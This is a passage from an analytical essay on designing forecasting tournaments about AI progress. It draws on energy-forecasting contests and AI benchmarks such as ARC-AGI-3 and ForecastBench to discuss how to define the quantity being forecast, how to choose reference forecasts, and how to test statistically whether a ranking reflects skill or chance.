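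The cable fault at Hornsea 1 was harder to deal with, because it changed what the wind farm could deliver. Browell and colleagues say they overlooked telling contestants about the official outage notices, which a professional forecaster would have been following, so they restarted the contest. They kept the 37 hours in which negative electricity prices affected the results, although no team reported allowing for negative prices.

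The organisers seem to have been right in both cases. Their mistake was failing to prepare entrants before the contest opened. Negative prices were part of the market that entrants had agreed to forecast, and deleting every surprising hour would remove many of the hours that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

HEFTcom lost less than three weeks when it restarted. A tournament on AI progress can't restart a twelve-month question in its eleventh month, so its organisers have to name the data source, the version and the exceptions before forecasting begins.

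### One AI benchmark with several scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can go wrong if tournament organizers don't define the quantity to be forecast. This AI benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the AI system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores systems on how few actions they need compared with people.

Testing a model on these games requires a harness, which is software that passes the model each new screen and controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages. With this version, its model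 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games instead of 13.3%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores use one standard approach, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with and without such settings, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores. ARC Prize did the same for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

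| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI argues that people use its models with these settings switched on, so a test without them understates what the models can do. ARC Prize thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should manage with the standard set-up, which also gives every company's model the same conditions. Both are good reasons, and a tournament doesn't have to choose between them. But the wording of the question determines whether a forecaster who predicted 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra was off by 0.3 points or 30.

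Naming the official leaderboard would not have been enough to define the quantity, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now carries results from both set-ups, a policy the foundation announced in September. A forecaster asked in July for the best official score at the end of the year would have had to predict the foundation's testing policy as well as AI progress.

Besides the set-up, scores depend on how much reasoning the testers allow and which games they use. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning allowed, and it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, but it scored 13.3% on the public games in the same set-up. For the earlier versions of the benchmark, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports leading scores only on private or semi-private games, to reduce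 the risk of contamination.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions another set-up, by Nvidia, that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize also runs a Kaggle contest with strict limits on computing power. The 2026 winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

"When will AI match humans on ARC-AGI-3?" is also ambiguous. People can solve all the games, which suggests a threshold of 100%. But the score depends on the number of actions as well, and OpenAI estimated from the logs that the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-6 Astra's standard score falls between the two, so whether it has matched humans depends on the threshold.

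Companies also revise the scores they publish. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed, according to TNW. The post first gave a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a score of 87.8% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, then 78%, then 83%. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run.

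If a tournament had resolved a question from that post, the outcome would have depended on what hour somebody checked it. GEFCom2017's rule of using the version current at evaluation works here only if the organisers also specify the evaluation date. Using an independent evaluator's figure would be better still, with the date set a few weeks after the period ends so that the evaluator has time to correct errors.

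An AI benchmark can also keep its name while its contents change. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 61 at its launch. TNW reports that version 4.2, which had harder tasks, came out the next day. By late November, OpenAI's charts used version 5.0.1, and Mowshowitz gives a score of 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who compared the two scores would conclude that OpenAI had made almost no progress, although the newer model had taken a harder test.

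Statisticians have the same problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they solve it by pricing both baskets in the same month. The maintainers of an AI benchmark can likewise run one model on both versions. If that model scores 61 on the old version and 50 on the new one, a later model's 62 on the new version corresponds to roughly 73 on the old. The conversion is approximate because the gap between versions may differ from model to model.

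ForecastBench's superforecasters answered its questions once, in July 2024, but their published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). The organisers add a term for the average difficulty of all the market questions before converting results to the index, and this term had risen by 36.9% as harder questions were added. AI systems' scores depend on the same term, so a tournament question on whether any system will reach 78 by a certain date could resolve no because the benchmark's questions got harder.

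### Saturated tests and unreleased models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes three AI benchmarks as saturated, meaning that scores are near the maximum: the hardest tier of FrontierMath (98%), the security test ExploitBench (100%) and ARC-AGI-3 in its adapted form. Organisers learn almost nothing from a question about a saturated test, and it can distort a skill score. The adapted ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 99.9% to 100% between September and November, so a forecast of no change was off by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who forecast 99% was off by 1 point, which gives a skill score of −900% relative to the no-change forecast.

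Organisers can set a score at which to retire a test when they write the question, for example by opening no new rounds once the best score passes 95%. They can also switch to forecasting the cost of reaching a given score, which can keep falling for years after the score has stopped rising. GPT-6 Astra's six runs with the adapted set-up all scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, and they cost between $17,000 and $24,000 each.

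Maintainers may also withdraw or replace a test. It is fairer to resolve questions that depended on the old test using the last score published before the change than to cancel them. Maintainers usually retire a test because AI systems have mastered it, so cancelling these questions would remove the cases of fastest progress and make forecasters who had expected slow progress look more accurate than they were.

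A different problem arises when companies publish scores from models or settings that the public can't use. In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 scores that came from an internal version. According to TNW, one of the scores that OpenAI revised in September, 11.5% on ExploitBench for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

Organisers could count only models that the public can use. That is easy to check, but it measures what companies choose to release. HEFTcom had a similar problem when a cable fault left Hornsea 1's turbines able to produce more power than the cable could carry. The contest scored only the power that reached the grid, which was the right quantity for electricity traders. A government worried about dangerous capabilities also needs to know what unreleased models can do. An AI tournament can ask for forecasts of both the best score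 by a publicly available model and the best score that a named independent evaluator reports for any model.

"Publicly available" also needs a definition. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited group of organisations and reached paying subscribers over the following days.

A question that deals with all this is long. It might ask for the highest ARC-AGI-3 score that ARC Prize's leaderboard shows at noon UTC on 31 January 2028. Only scores on the semi-private games, in the standard set-up and at any reasoning level, would count, and only for models that any paying customer could use on 31 December 2027. If ARC Prize changes the games or the set-up before then, the last score before the change counts. Panellists won't have time to read a paragraph like this for every question, so organisers could write one set of standard conditions for all their benchmark questions and print only the exceptions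 beside each.

### Reference forecasts in energy contests

Once organisers have defined the quantity, they can measure how much entrants improved on a simple reference forecast. In GEFCom2012, the winning load teams' errors were about 30% lower than those of Tao's Vanilla Benchmark, a regression model. The benchmark was already reasonable, so the 30% came from many smaller improvements, such as modelling temperature in more detail and treating holidays separately. A researcher who makes only one of these improvements should expect a smaller gain.

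To qualify in BigDEAL 2022, teams had to beat the reference forecast in at least one of three tracks (hourly load, peak size and peak timing). The reference forecast was a regression named after the recency effect, the influence of the previous hours' temperatures on the current load. Only 14 teams qualified, although Hong and Shukla report that between 40 and 43 teams completed each track.

Promoting teams that beat the reference forecast, rather than a fixed number of teams, avoids letting weak teams through in a weak year. But the three tracks gave each team three chances to beat the reference by luck.

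Even a crude reference can be hard to beat. In the 2021 contest, the reference was the load on the last similar day, and Farrokhabadi and colleagues found that only nine teams had a clearly lower error. The top five reduced the error by 20% to 30%, and the next four by 10% or less. The pandemic probably helped this reference, because the load from a few days earlier already reflected people's new habits, while a model trained on 2018 data did not.

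HEFTcom had two reference forecasts, so it shows how much a skill score depends on which reference is used. For one, the organisers gave all the teams a simple method, which had an average pinball loss of 53.58 megawatt-hours. For the other, they entered a sophisticated system under the team name quantopia, which had a loss of 25.38. The table gives skill scores calculated from the losses that Browell and colleagues published.

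| Team | Average pinball loss (MWh) | Skill against the simple reference | Skill against quantopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 59% | 13% |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 57% | 9% |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 54% | 3% |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 | 52% | −1% |

The simple reference didn't account for the damaged cable, so SVK's 59% doesn't mean that its forecasters were twice as good as GEFCom2012's winners, whose figure was 30%. Quantopia was much harder to beat, but the organisers kept its method secret for commercial reasons, so nobody can run it in another contest. A large part of the Vanilla regression's value is that researchers can rerun it on any load data.

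If organisers fill in missed forecasts with the reference, its strength also affects teams that miss deadlines. Filling gaps this way rewarded some weak teams in 2021 but was a penalty in HEFTcom. One team there missed 89 of the 90 deadlines and finished with the same loss as the reference, 53.58, which was more than twice the winner's. ForecastBench fills in 50% for a missing answer, which is also a penalty for any reasonably good forecaster.

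### No change or a trend

The nearest equivalent of copying the last similar day is to forecast that the best score on an AI benchmark will stay where it is. This has been a very weak reference forecast. The winning score in ARC Prize's Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. A forecast of no change would have been off by 67 points, and any forecast of progress would have beaten it.

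Forecasters haven't always beaten a "no change" forecast by much. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. They were off by 38 points and "no change" was off by 43, so their skill score was only 13%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) also reports that they overestimated progress on another benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers can handle images deliberately altered to fool them.

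A fitted trend is usually a harder reference forecast to beat. METR's best-known measure is the length of software tasks that an AI system completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months more recently. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was at about 59 minutes. METR later estimated about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

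| Reference forecast made in February 2025 | Forecast for November 2025 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 59 minutes | 2.3 |
| Doubling every seven months | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1.0 |
| Doubling every four months | 4 hours 41 minutes | 0.04 |

The faster trend was almost exactly right, but METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty, so we can't really distinguish the two trends from this one measurement. The comparison does show that a trend can give different reference forecasts depending on the period it is fitted to. The organisers have to say in advance which period they will use, or they can pick whichever version makes their forecasters look best.

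Extrapolating a trend can fail badly near a ceiling. On ARC-AGI-3's official test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Adding the same number of points again gives an impossible 118% for the next model. A more sensible method multiplies the odds of success (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by the same factor each time, which gives 97%. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3%, so the odds-based forecast was off by 27 points, while a forecast of no change from GPT-6 Astra's score was off by less than 8.

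An AI tournament should therefore publish at least two reference forecasts, one that assumes no change and one that follows a trend, and calculate both before the first deadline. For quantities without an upper limit, the trend can assume a constant doubling time. For test scores, it should use the odds. Entrants who can't beat both forecasts over a few dozen questions add little to what a spreadsheet could do, though statistical tests are needed to tell whether a small lead is real.

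When a tournament asks entrants for quantiles, the reference forecast needs them too. The organisers can build them from the trend's past errors at the same lead time. If the trend was too low by at least two doublings in one case out of ten, the 90% quantile goes two doublings above the trend's central forecast. METR's series is short, so these ranges would be rough, but they would reflect how often trends break.

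### The market price

When people bet on an event, the market price gives a probability, which can be the hardest reference forecast to beat. The best evidence comes from ForecastBench, where half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants see the market's probability from ten days before their answers are due. By August 2026, the benchmark had 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions of this kind. According to Dominus, 442 of them were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest.

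The test used ForecastBench's published scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date, ten days newer than the one in the question. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one. Some entrants who lost to the newer price may have matched the older one, so Dominus overstates the result a little in writing that the 442 lost to the price they were shown.

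An entrant who copied the price they were shown would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

The size of the effect is clearest in models that ForecastBench ran on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Someone who saw only the second number might conclude that the models were decent forecasters, but the models would have scored higher by repeating the price they were given.

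How good the superforecasters' record looks also depends on the reference forecast. Their Brier score on the 57 market questions that had resolved was 0.083, which is 67% better than always forecasting 50% and 17% better than the market price on the due date. Only the comparison with the market price measures what they added.

Organisers of AI tournaments who show forecasters a market price should also publish the score a forecaster would get by copying it. They should compare forecasts with the price recorded at the deadline, because a later price reflects news that the forecasters didn't have. It may be simpler not to show the price at all. Some forecasters will look it up anyway, but the rest will give independent opinions, which improve an average more than further copies of the market price would.

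The market price also has weaknesses as a reference. Insiders may have moved it, as in the bets on OpenAI's release dates, so losing to it doesn't necessarily show poor judgment. Dominus also found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. Forecasters can't improve much on those prices, so a tournament full of such questions would make the market look nearly unbeatable. Organisers could choose questions priced between, say, 10% and 90% when they open.

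Many of the questions that matter most for AI policy have no market, or one with so few bets that a single person can move the price. For these, the trend is the best reference available if the quantity has a history. A question such as whether a government will restrict the release of a model has neither a usable market nor a trend. The organisers can then use a base rate, such as how often governments have restricted other new technologies within a few years of their appearance. The rate depends on which technologies they count, and two sensible people could easily arrive at 5% and 20%. The organisers should choose one rate and publish their reasoning before the question opens, as they would for a trend.

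## Whether a ranking reflects skill or chance

The top-ranked entrant may only have been lucky, even when the quantity is well defined and the reference forecast is strong. Leads are often small compared with how much the scores would have changed if the organisers had tested a different month or different buildings.

### Margins in the ASHRAE contest

The five prizewinners in ASHRAE's 2019 contest scored between 1.231 and 1.237 on the private leaderboard. Miller and colleagues also report that the ninth-place team scored 1.241 and the 52nd-place team 1.25. The errors of the first- and 52nd-place teams therefore differed by only 1.5%. ASHRAE paid $10,000 for first place and $1,000 for fifth.

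Errors on a few meters could have produced these gaps. Suppose one team forecast 100 for a meter that read zero, while a rival forecast zero. On the contest's logarithmic scale, each hour of this mistake adds about 21 to the mistaken team's sum of squared errors. If the private score covered 20 million readings, 100 days of this mistake on one meter would equal the gap between first and second place. The same mistake on two of the 2,380 meters for about ten months would equal the gap between first and fifth. A team might have avoided the mistake through skill, by cleaning the data carefully, or by chance, because its model happened to suit those two buildings.

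The winners' places on the public leaderboard ranged from 12th to 48th, so none of the 11 teams at the top of that table won a prize. This shows that the public leaderboard couldn't put strong teams in order. It did pick out strong teams, since 48th of 3,614 is still in the top 1.4%. (The published figures contain at least one mistake. They give Yang, in 48th place, a public score of 0.936, which is better than the 0.937 of the team in 12th.)

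The public scores came from a different year and included the leaked readings, so the reshuffle doesn't show that the private ranking was luck. Only some of the 16 sites counted towards the prizes, so a single university could have greatly affected the ranking. Resampling the scored sites several hundred times would be a better test. If the same team still led, its lead would probably hold for other buildings too.

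### Resampling the days of the 2021 contest

The organisers of the 2021 load contest ran a test of this kind with only 30 days of forecasts. Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* lists every team's average error, and the skill scores in the table come from those errors.

| Place | Team | Average error (MW) | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | de Vilmarest and Goude | 10.84 | 30% |
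| 2 | Peng | 11.85 | 24% |
| 3 | Ziel | 11.89 | 23% |
| 4 | Oh, Park, Oh, Kim and Lee | 12.28 | 21% |
| 5 | Team 19 (unnamed) | 12.32 | 21% |
| 6 | Team 23 (unnamed) | 13.95 | 10% |
| 9 | Liu and Liu | 14.58 | 6% |
| | Reference forecast | 15.52 | 0% |

A bootstrap draws repeatedly from the data behind a score to estimate how much the score could vary by chance. For each team, Farrokhabadi and colleagues drew 30 days at random from the 30 in the contest, putting each day back after drawing it, so some days came up more than once and about 11 didn't come up at all. They then calculated the team's skill score over the days drawn. They did this 500 times, and the spread of the resulting scores showed how far the team's real score might have moved with a different mix of days.

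The method is called a block bootstrap because the computer drew whole days at a time. Errors in neighbouring hours are correlated, so drawing single hours would have made the spread too small.

The organisers resampled skill scores because they separate teams better than raw errors do. In an invented three-day example, a team's errors are 8, 10 and 21 megawatts, and the reference forecast's are 12, 15 and 27. A resample that draws the third day twice and the first day once gives the team an average error of 16.7 megawatts and a skill score of 24%. One that draws the first day twice and the second day once gives an average error of 8.7 megawatts and a skill score of 33%. The skill scores differ much less than the average errors because a hard day is hard for the reference forecast too.

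In the real contest, the winners' skill scores were clearly better than those of the second- and third-place teams, and the top five teams' scores were clearly better than everyone else's. The resampling gave only weak evidence that Peng was better than Ziel. It couldn't distinguish fourth place from fifth, or the teams in sixth through ninth from one another.

The committee also used the Diebold-Mariano test, which compares two forecasters directly. For each period, subtract one forecaster's error from the other's. Call the average of these differences *d*, their number *T*, and their variance *V*, after an allowance for correlation between neighbouring periods. The test statistic is

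*d* / √(*V*/*T*).

If the two forecasters are equally good, the statistic will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The winners' average error was 1.005 megawatts lower than Peng's. Suppose, for illustration, that the daily gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.5 megawatts and that the days were independent. Over 30 days, the standard error of the average gap is then 2.5/√30, or 0.46 megawatts. The winners' lead is 2.2 times the standard error, above the 1.96 required for significance at the 5% level. Peng's lead over Ziel was 0.041 megawatts. With the same daily variation, it would take about 14,000 days, or 39 years, for a lead that small to be significant.

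The test confirmed that the winners were better than everyone else, but it didn't separate the other top-ten teams from their neighbours in the ranking. Comparing every pair among ten teams and a reference forecast takes 55 tests, and about three would look significant by chance if all the forecasts were equally good. Farrokhabadi and colleagues therefore added a test that compares a whole group at once. It showed no significant differences among the teams ranked second to fifth, or within a lower group made up of the teams ranked sixth to tenth and the reference forecast. So the bootstrap supports the view that the teams ranked sixth to ninth beat the reference forecast, but the group test doesn't.

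All 30 days fell in January and February, so neither method can show how well the teams would have forecast in another season, such as summer. The bootstrap also draws days one at a time, which ignores cold spells that last most of a week and so slightly understates the uncertainty.

### Joint places and repeated success

The organisers suggested that future contests give joint places to teams whose scores are statistically indistinguishable. Their own rules already allowed this, and defined a tie as a statistically insignificant difference in average error. They still announced a first, a second and a third, with prizes of $5,000, $3,500 and $1,500. If the four teams from second to fifth had tied and shared the two smaller prizes, each would have received $1,250. Instead, Peng got $2,000 more than Ziel for a lead of 0.3%, and the teams in fourth and fifth got nothing.

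Ties are hard to handle because team A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, although A is clearly better than C. One solution is to give first place to the best team and every team indistinguishable from it, then repeat this with the remaining teams. Organisers should choose the test and the threshold before the contest, since afterwards they would know which teams each choice would favour.

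A longer contest separates teams better. Browell and colleagues report that after the first month of HEFTcom, the 2024 wind and solar contest, few teams were ever more than two places from their final rank. This is weak evidence of stable skill, because the ranking used a running average and a third of the final score was already fixed by then. A fairer check is to rank teams separately on the first month and on the last two months. BridgeForCast was 13th in the first ranking and first in the second.

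Success in a second contest is even better evidence of skill, because the data are new. Florian Ziel came third in 2021 after finishing second in GEFCom2017's open-data track. Two of the three winners of GEFCom2017's final match, the Slovak company Tangent Works and a team from Budapest, had also won prizes in the qualifying match. These records somewhat overstate the evidence for skill, since people who did badly once are less likely to enter again.

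### Entrants who leave and forecasts that never arrive

Many entrants in energy forecasting contests don't finish. In a 2021 contest, 20 of 37 entrants finished, and in HEFTcom 24 of 66 did. Tenth place in HEFTcom is therefore tenth of 24 or tenth of 66, depending on whether the organisers count those who finished or those who started.

When teams drop out, the remaining teams also look better than they are. Some of the poor starts that drove teams out of HEFTcom were bad luck, so the teams that stayed had, on average, slightly lucky first weeks, which counted towards their final scores. Organisers can reduce this bias by leaving an opening period out of the final score. They can also publish the record of every team that started, as HEFTcom's organisers did for all 66.

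That full record shows that official ranks depended on filing a report as well as on accuracy. The team PI9 had an average loss of 31.12 megawatt-hours, which would have put it 15th, but it received no rank because it filed no report. Two teams that did worse than the organisers' simple reference forecast were ranked 23rd and 24th.

Organisers also have to decide what to do when an entrant misses a deadline. The rules differ, and each of them favours somebody.

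| Contest | What replaces a missed forecast | Who gains by missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 load contest | The reference forecast | Teams worse than the reference |
| HEFTcom | A weak reference forecast | Very few teams |
| BigDEAL 2022, final | The team's own worst rank | Nobody |
| ForecastBench | A probability of 50% | Forecasters who do worse than 50% would |
| FutureEval | Nothing, so the total stays the same | Bots that score below average |

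In 2021, Team 11 missed five days, the most that the rules allowed, and finished second from last with an average error of 21.4 megawatts. If the reference forecast's error on those five days was about average, the team's error on its own 25 days was 22.6 megawatts, so missing the deadlines improved its score by more than a megawatt. The fourth-placed team missed one day, which increased its average error by about 0.1 megawatts. Neither case changed the ranking, but the organisers recognised that a stronger team could have benefited and started a dispute.

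The BigDEAL rule is harder to exploit. Teams received a rank in each of six rounds, and only their best five counted towards the championship (Hong and Shukla, 2022, *BigDEAL Challenge 2022 Final Leaderboard*). A team that missed a round received its own worst rank for it. For example, a team that came 2nd, 3rd, 4th, 5th and 9th and missed the sixth round would get another 9th. One of the two 9ths would drop out, and the team's five actual results would all count. Missing a round therefore never helps, and it uses up the team's one chance to discard a bad result.

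Adding up ranks across rounds discards the size of each lead. A team may come second whether it loses a round by 0.1% or by 10%, so in a close field the ranks are mostly noise. But ranks also limit the effect of one very bad round. If HEFTcom had ranked teams by round, ProbProfit's one faulty number would have hurt its result in only one round.

### Errors in the scoring

Mistakes by the organisers can also change who wins. According to a footnote in the August 2017 announcement of GEFCom2017's results (IEEE, 2017), the organisers found an error in the original scores for the qualifying match, and correcting it put Tangent Works among the winners. The announcement lists four winning teams in Tangent Works' track, with Tangent Works at the top, although each track was meant to have three. The organisers seem to have added a winner without taking a prize from anyone.

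A technical fault lowered one forecaster's rank by even more places in 2021. It affected the first three submissions from Team 6, entered by Sukanta Basu, and the team finished 16th. Without those three days, it would have come eighth. Three years later, a HEFTcom team called sukantabasu came seventh, which suggests that eighth place better reflected Basu's skill.

No statistical test on the published scores would have caught either problem, because a bootstrap takes the errors as given. The best protection is to let other people redo the calculation. ForecastBench publishes its scoring code, forecasts and difficulty estimates, so Dominus could recalculate the superforecasters' market score from the raw files. The result was 75.58, which matched the published 75.6. An AI tournament can publish the same materials once its questions have resolved, and can give entrants a week to check their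 scores before it announces a winner.

### What winners' reports can prove about methods

Organisers usually ask the best teams how they did it, but the methods those teams describe aren't necessarily the best ones, because losing teams often used them too. All five winners of the ASHRAE competition used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. So did almost 84% of the 415 analyses that contestants shared publicly, including some from teams ranked below 3,000th.

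HEFTcom's organisers found the same pattern in the 37 reports they received. Most teams used most of the popular techniques, so Browell and colleagues attributed the differences to how well each team applied them. For example, stronger teams chose input variables by testing which ones improved forecasts on held-back data, while weaker teams chose theirs by looking at charts.

Nine of the top ten teams in HEFTcom forecast wind and solar separately, compared with 75% of all teams. That count alone is weak evidence that teams should do so. If 28 of the 37 reporting teams forecast them separately, ten teams drawn at random would include at least nine that did about one time in five. Separate forecasting may still be the better approach, since it made it easier to adjust for the damaged cable.

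An experiment that changes one thing at a time is much more informative. For example, SVK tested the effect of adding a source of weather forecasts and found the 8% improvement. If that improvement held during the contest, SVK would have averaged about 24.1 megawatt-hours without the extra source and come second to UI BUD, which used no additional weather data. Released data let other researchers run the same kind of experiment on any team's published method, but repeated testing on the same data makes the results less reliable. Kaggle still scores late entries against ASHRAE's private data, and anyone who submits enough of them will eventually fit their method to patterns peculiar to 2018.

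FutureEval provides examples of both kinds of evidence. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), Wilson describes a survey of bot makers that was used to compare 33 features of their bots with the bots' scores. Four features had p-values below 0.05, but one or two would by chance, and none survived a correction for the number of tests. Metaculus also ran eight pairs of its own bots, which differed only in how much reasoning the model did. The bot that reasoned more won in all eight pairs, which would happen once in 256 times if reasoning made no difference. The pairs all answered the same questions, so this evidence is weaker than that figure implies, but it is still much stronger than the survey's.

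Organisers of a tournament on AI progress could learn more from a randomised experiment than from studying the winners' written reasoning. For instance, they could show a randomly chosen half of the forecasters a fitted trend before they answer.

### One surprise that moves many questions

A standard formula shows how much it matters that the outcomes of AI questions tend to move together. Suppose that two forecasters answer *n* questions, and that for any two questions the differences between their scores have correlation *r*. The average difference is then as uncertain as it would be with

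*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. This is the effective sample size. The XPT had 38 resolved questions. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 38/12.1, or about three.

| Questions | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 13 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 200 | 200 | 18 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

Adding questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of questions cannot exceed 1/*r*. The same formula applies to hourly loads. If errors within a day had a correlation of 0.5 and different days were independent, the 720 hours of the 2021 contest would be equivalent to about 58 independent hours.

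The correlation that matters is between the differences in two forecasters' scores on different questions. A breakthrough that surprises both forecasters equally leaves the gap between their scores unchanged. But if one expects fast progress and the other expects slow progress, the same breakthrough widens the gap on every question it affects. Forecasters in a tournament on AI progress probably differ mainly in how fast they expect progress to be.

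The XPT, in which both groups underestimated AI progress, is an example of this effect. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
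| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, getting about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. If one surprise, faster progress in language models, caused all four outcomes, they provide about as much evidence as a single question. The average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, then favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The correct ratio is somewhere between these two, but four questions are too few to estimate it.

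Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. By contrast, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A tournament of this size can therefore identify people who are much worse than the rest, but it can't rank the good forecasters.

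Organisers can raise the effective number of questions by spreading them over subjects and periods whose outcomes are less closely correlated. Forty questions about one year of AI progress, with a correlation of 0.3, count as about three independent ones. Ten questions in each of four unrelated periods would count as about 11, but this is a best case because successive years of AI progress aren't really unrelated. Adding questions on regulation, electricity supply and public opinion would help more than adding another AI benchmark. In FutureEval, Metaculus instead gives some questions less weight when their outcomes may be linked.

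Organisers can estimate the uncertainty with a block bootstrap that uses themes or quarters as the blocks instead of days. With only three or four blocks, the estimate will be very rough, and listing entrants' scores alphabetically by name is then more honest than ranking them.

### The parity finding on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 finding of parity on tests of each leading AI system against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time.

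A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart, and confidence intervals help distinguish the two cases. For market questions, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from each forecaster's, so a more negative number is better. Cassi's figure was −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters' was −0.0173, with an interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. If we treat the two as independent, Cassi's system could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. That range is wider than the superforecasters' lead over the market, so the two could be equally good, or either could be clearly better.

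Much of the uncertainty comes from the human forecasts, because only 57 market questions had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 count as much toward the overall score as the humans' 521 resolved forecasts on questions from data series, so one market question weighs as much as about nine data-series forecasts. If the superforecasters said 90% on a market question when the market said 60%, their average lead over the market would differ by 0.0105 depending on the outcome, which is more than half of their current lead.

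Two forecasters' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. According to ForecastBench (2025), the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 in the original round (interval 0.076 to 0.116), while the public's median forecast scored 0.121 (interval 0.101 to 0.141). The intervals overlap, but the difference was highly significant (p < 0.001). Both groups had answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare them question by question, much as the Diebold-Mariano test does, which removed the effect of luck they shared.

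The AI systems of 2026 and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their scores can't be compared question by question. ForecastBench instead adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score. For data questions, it uses a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If they answer the same questions as the AI systems, a few hundred outcomes should be much better evidence of relative skill than the present data.

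Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison is also unfair, because the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. This limits what parity means, but it doesn't affect the statistics. Parity with superforecasters working alone would still be a considerable achievement for an AI system.

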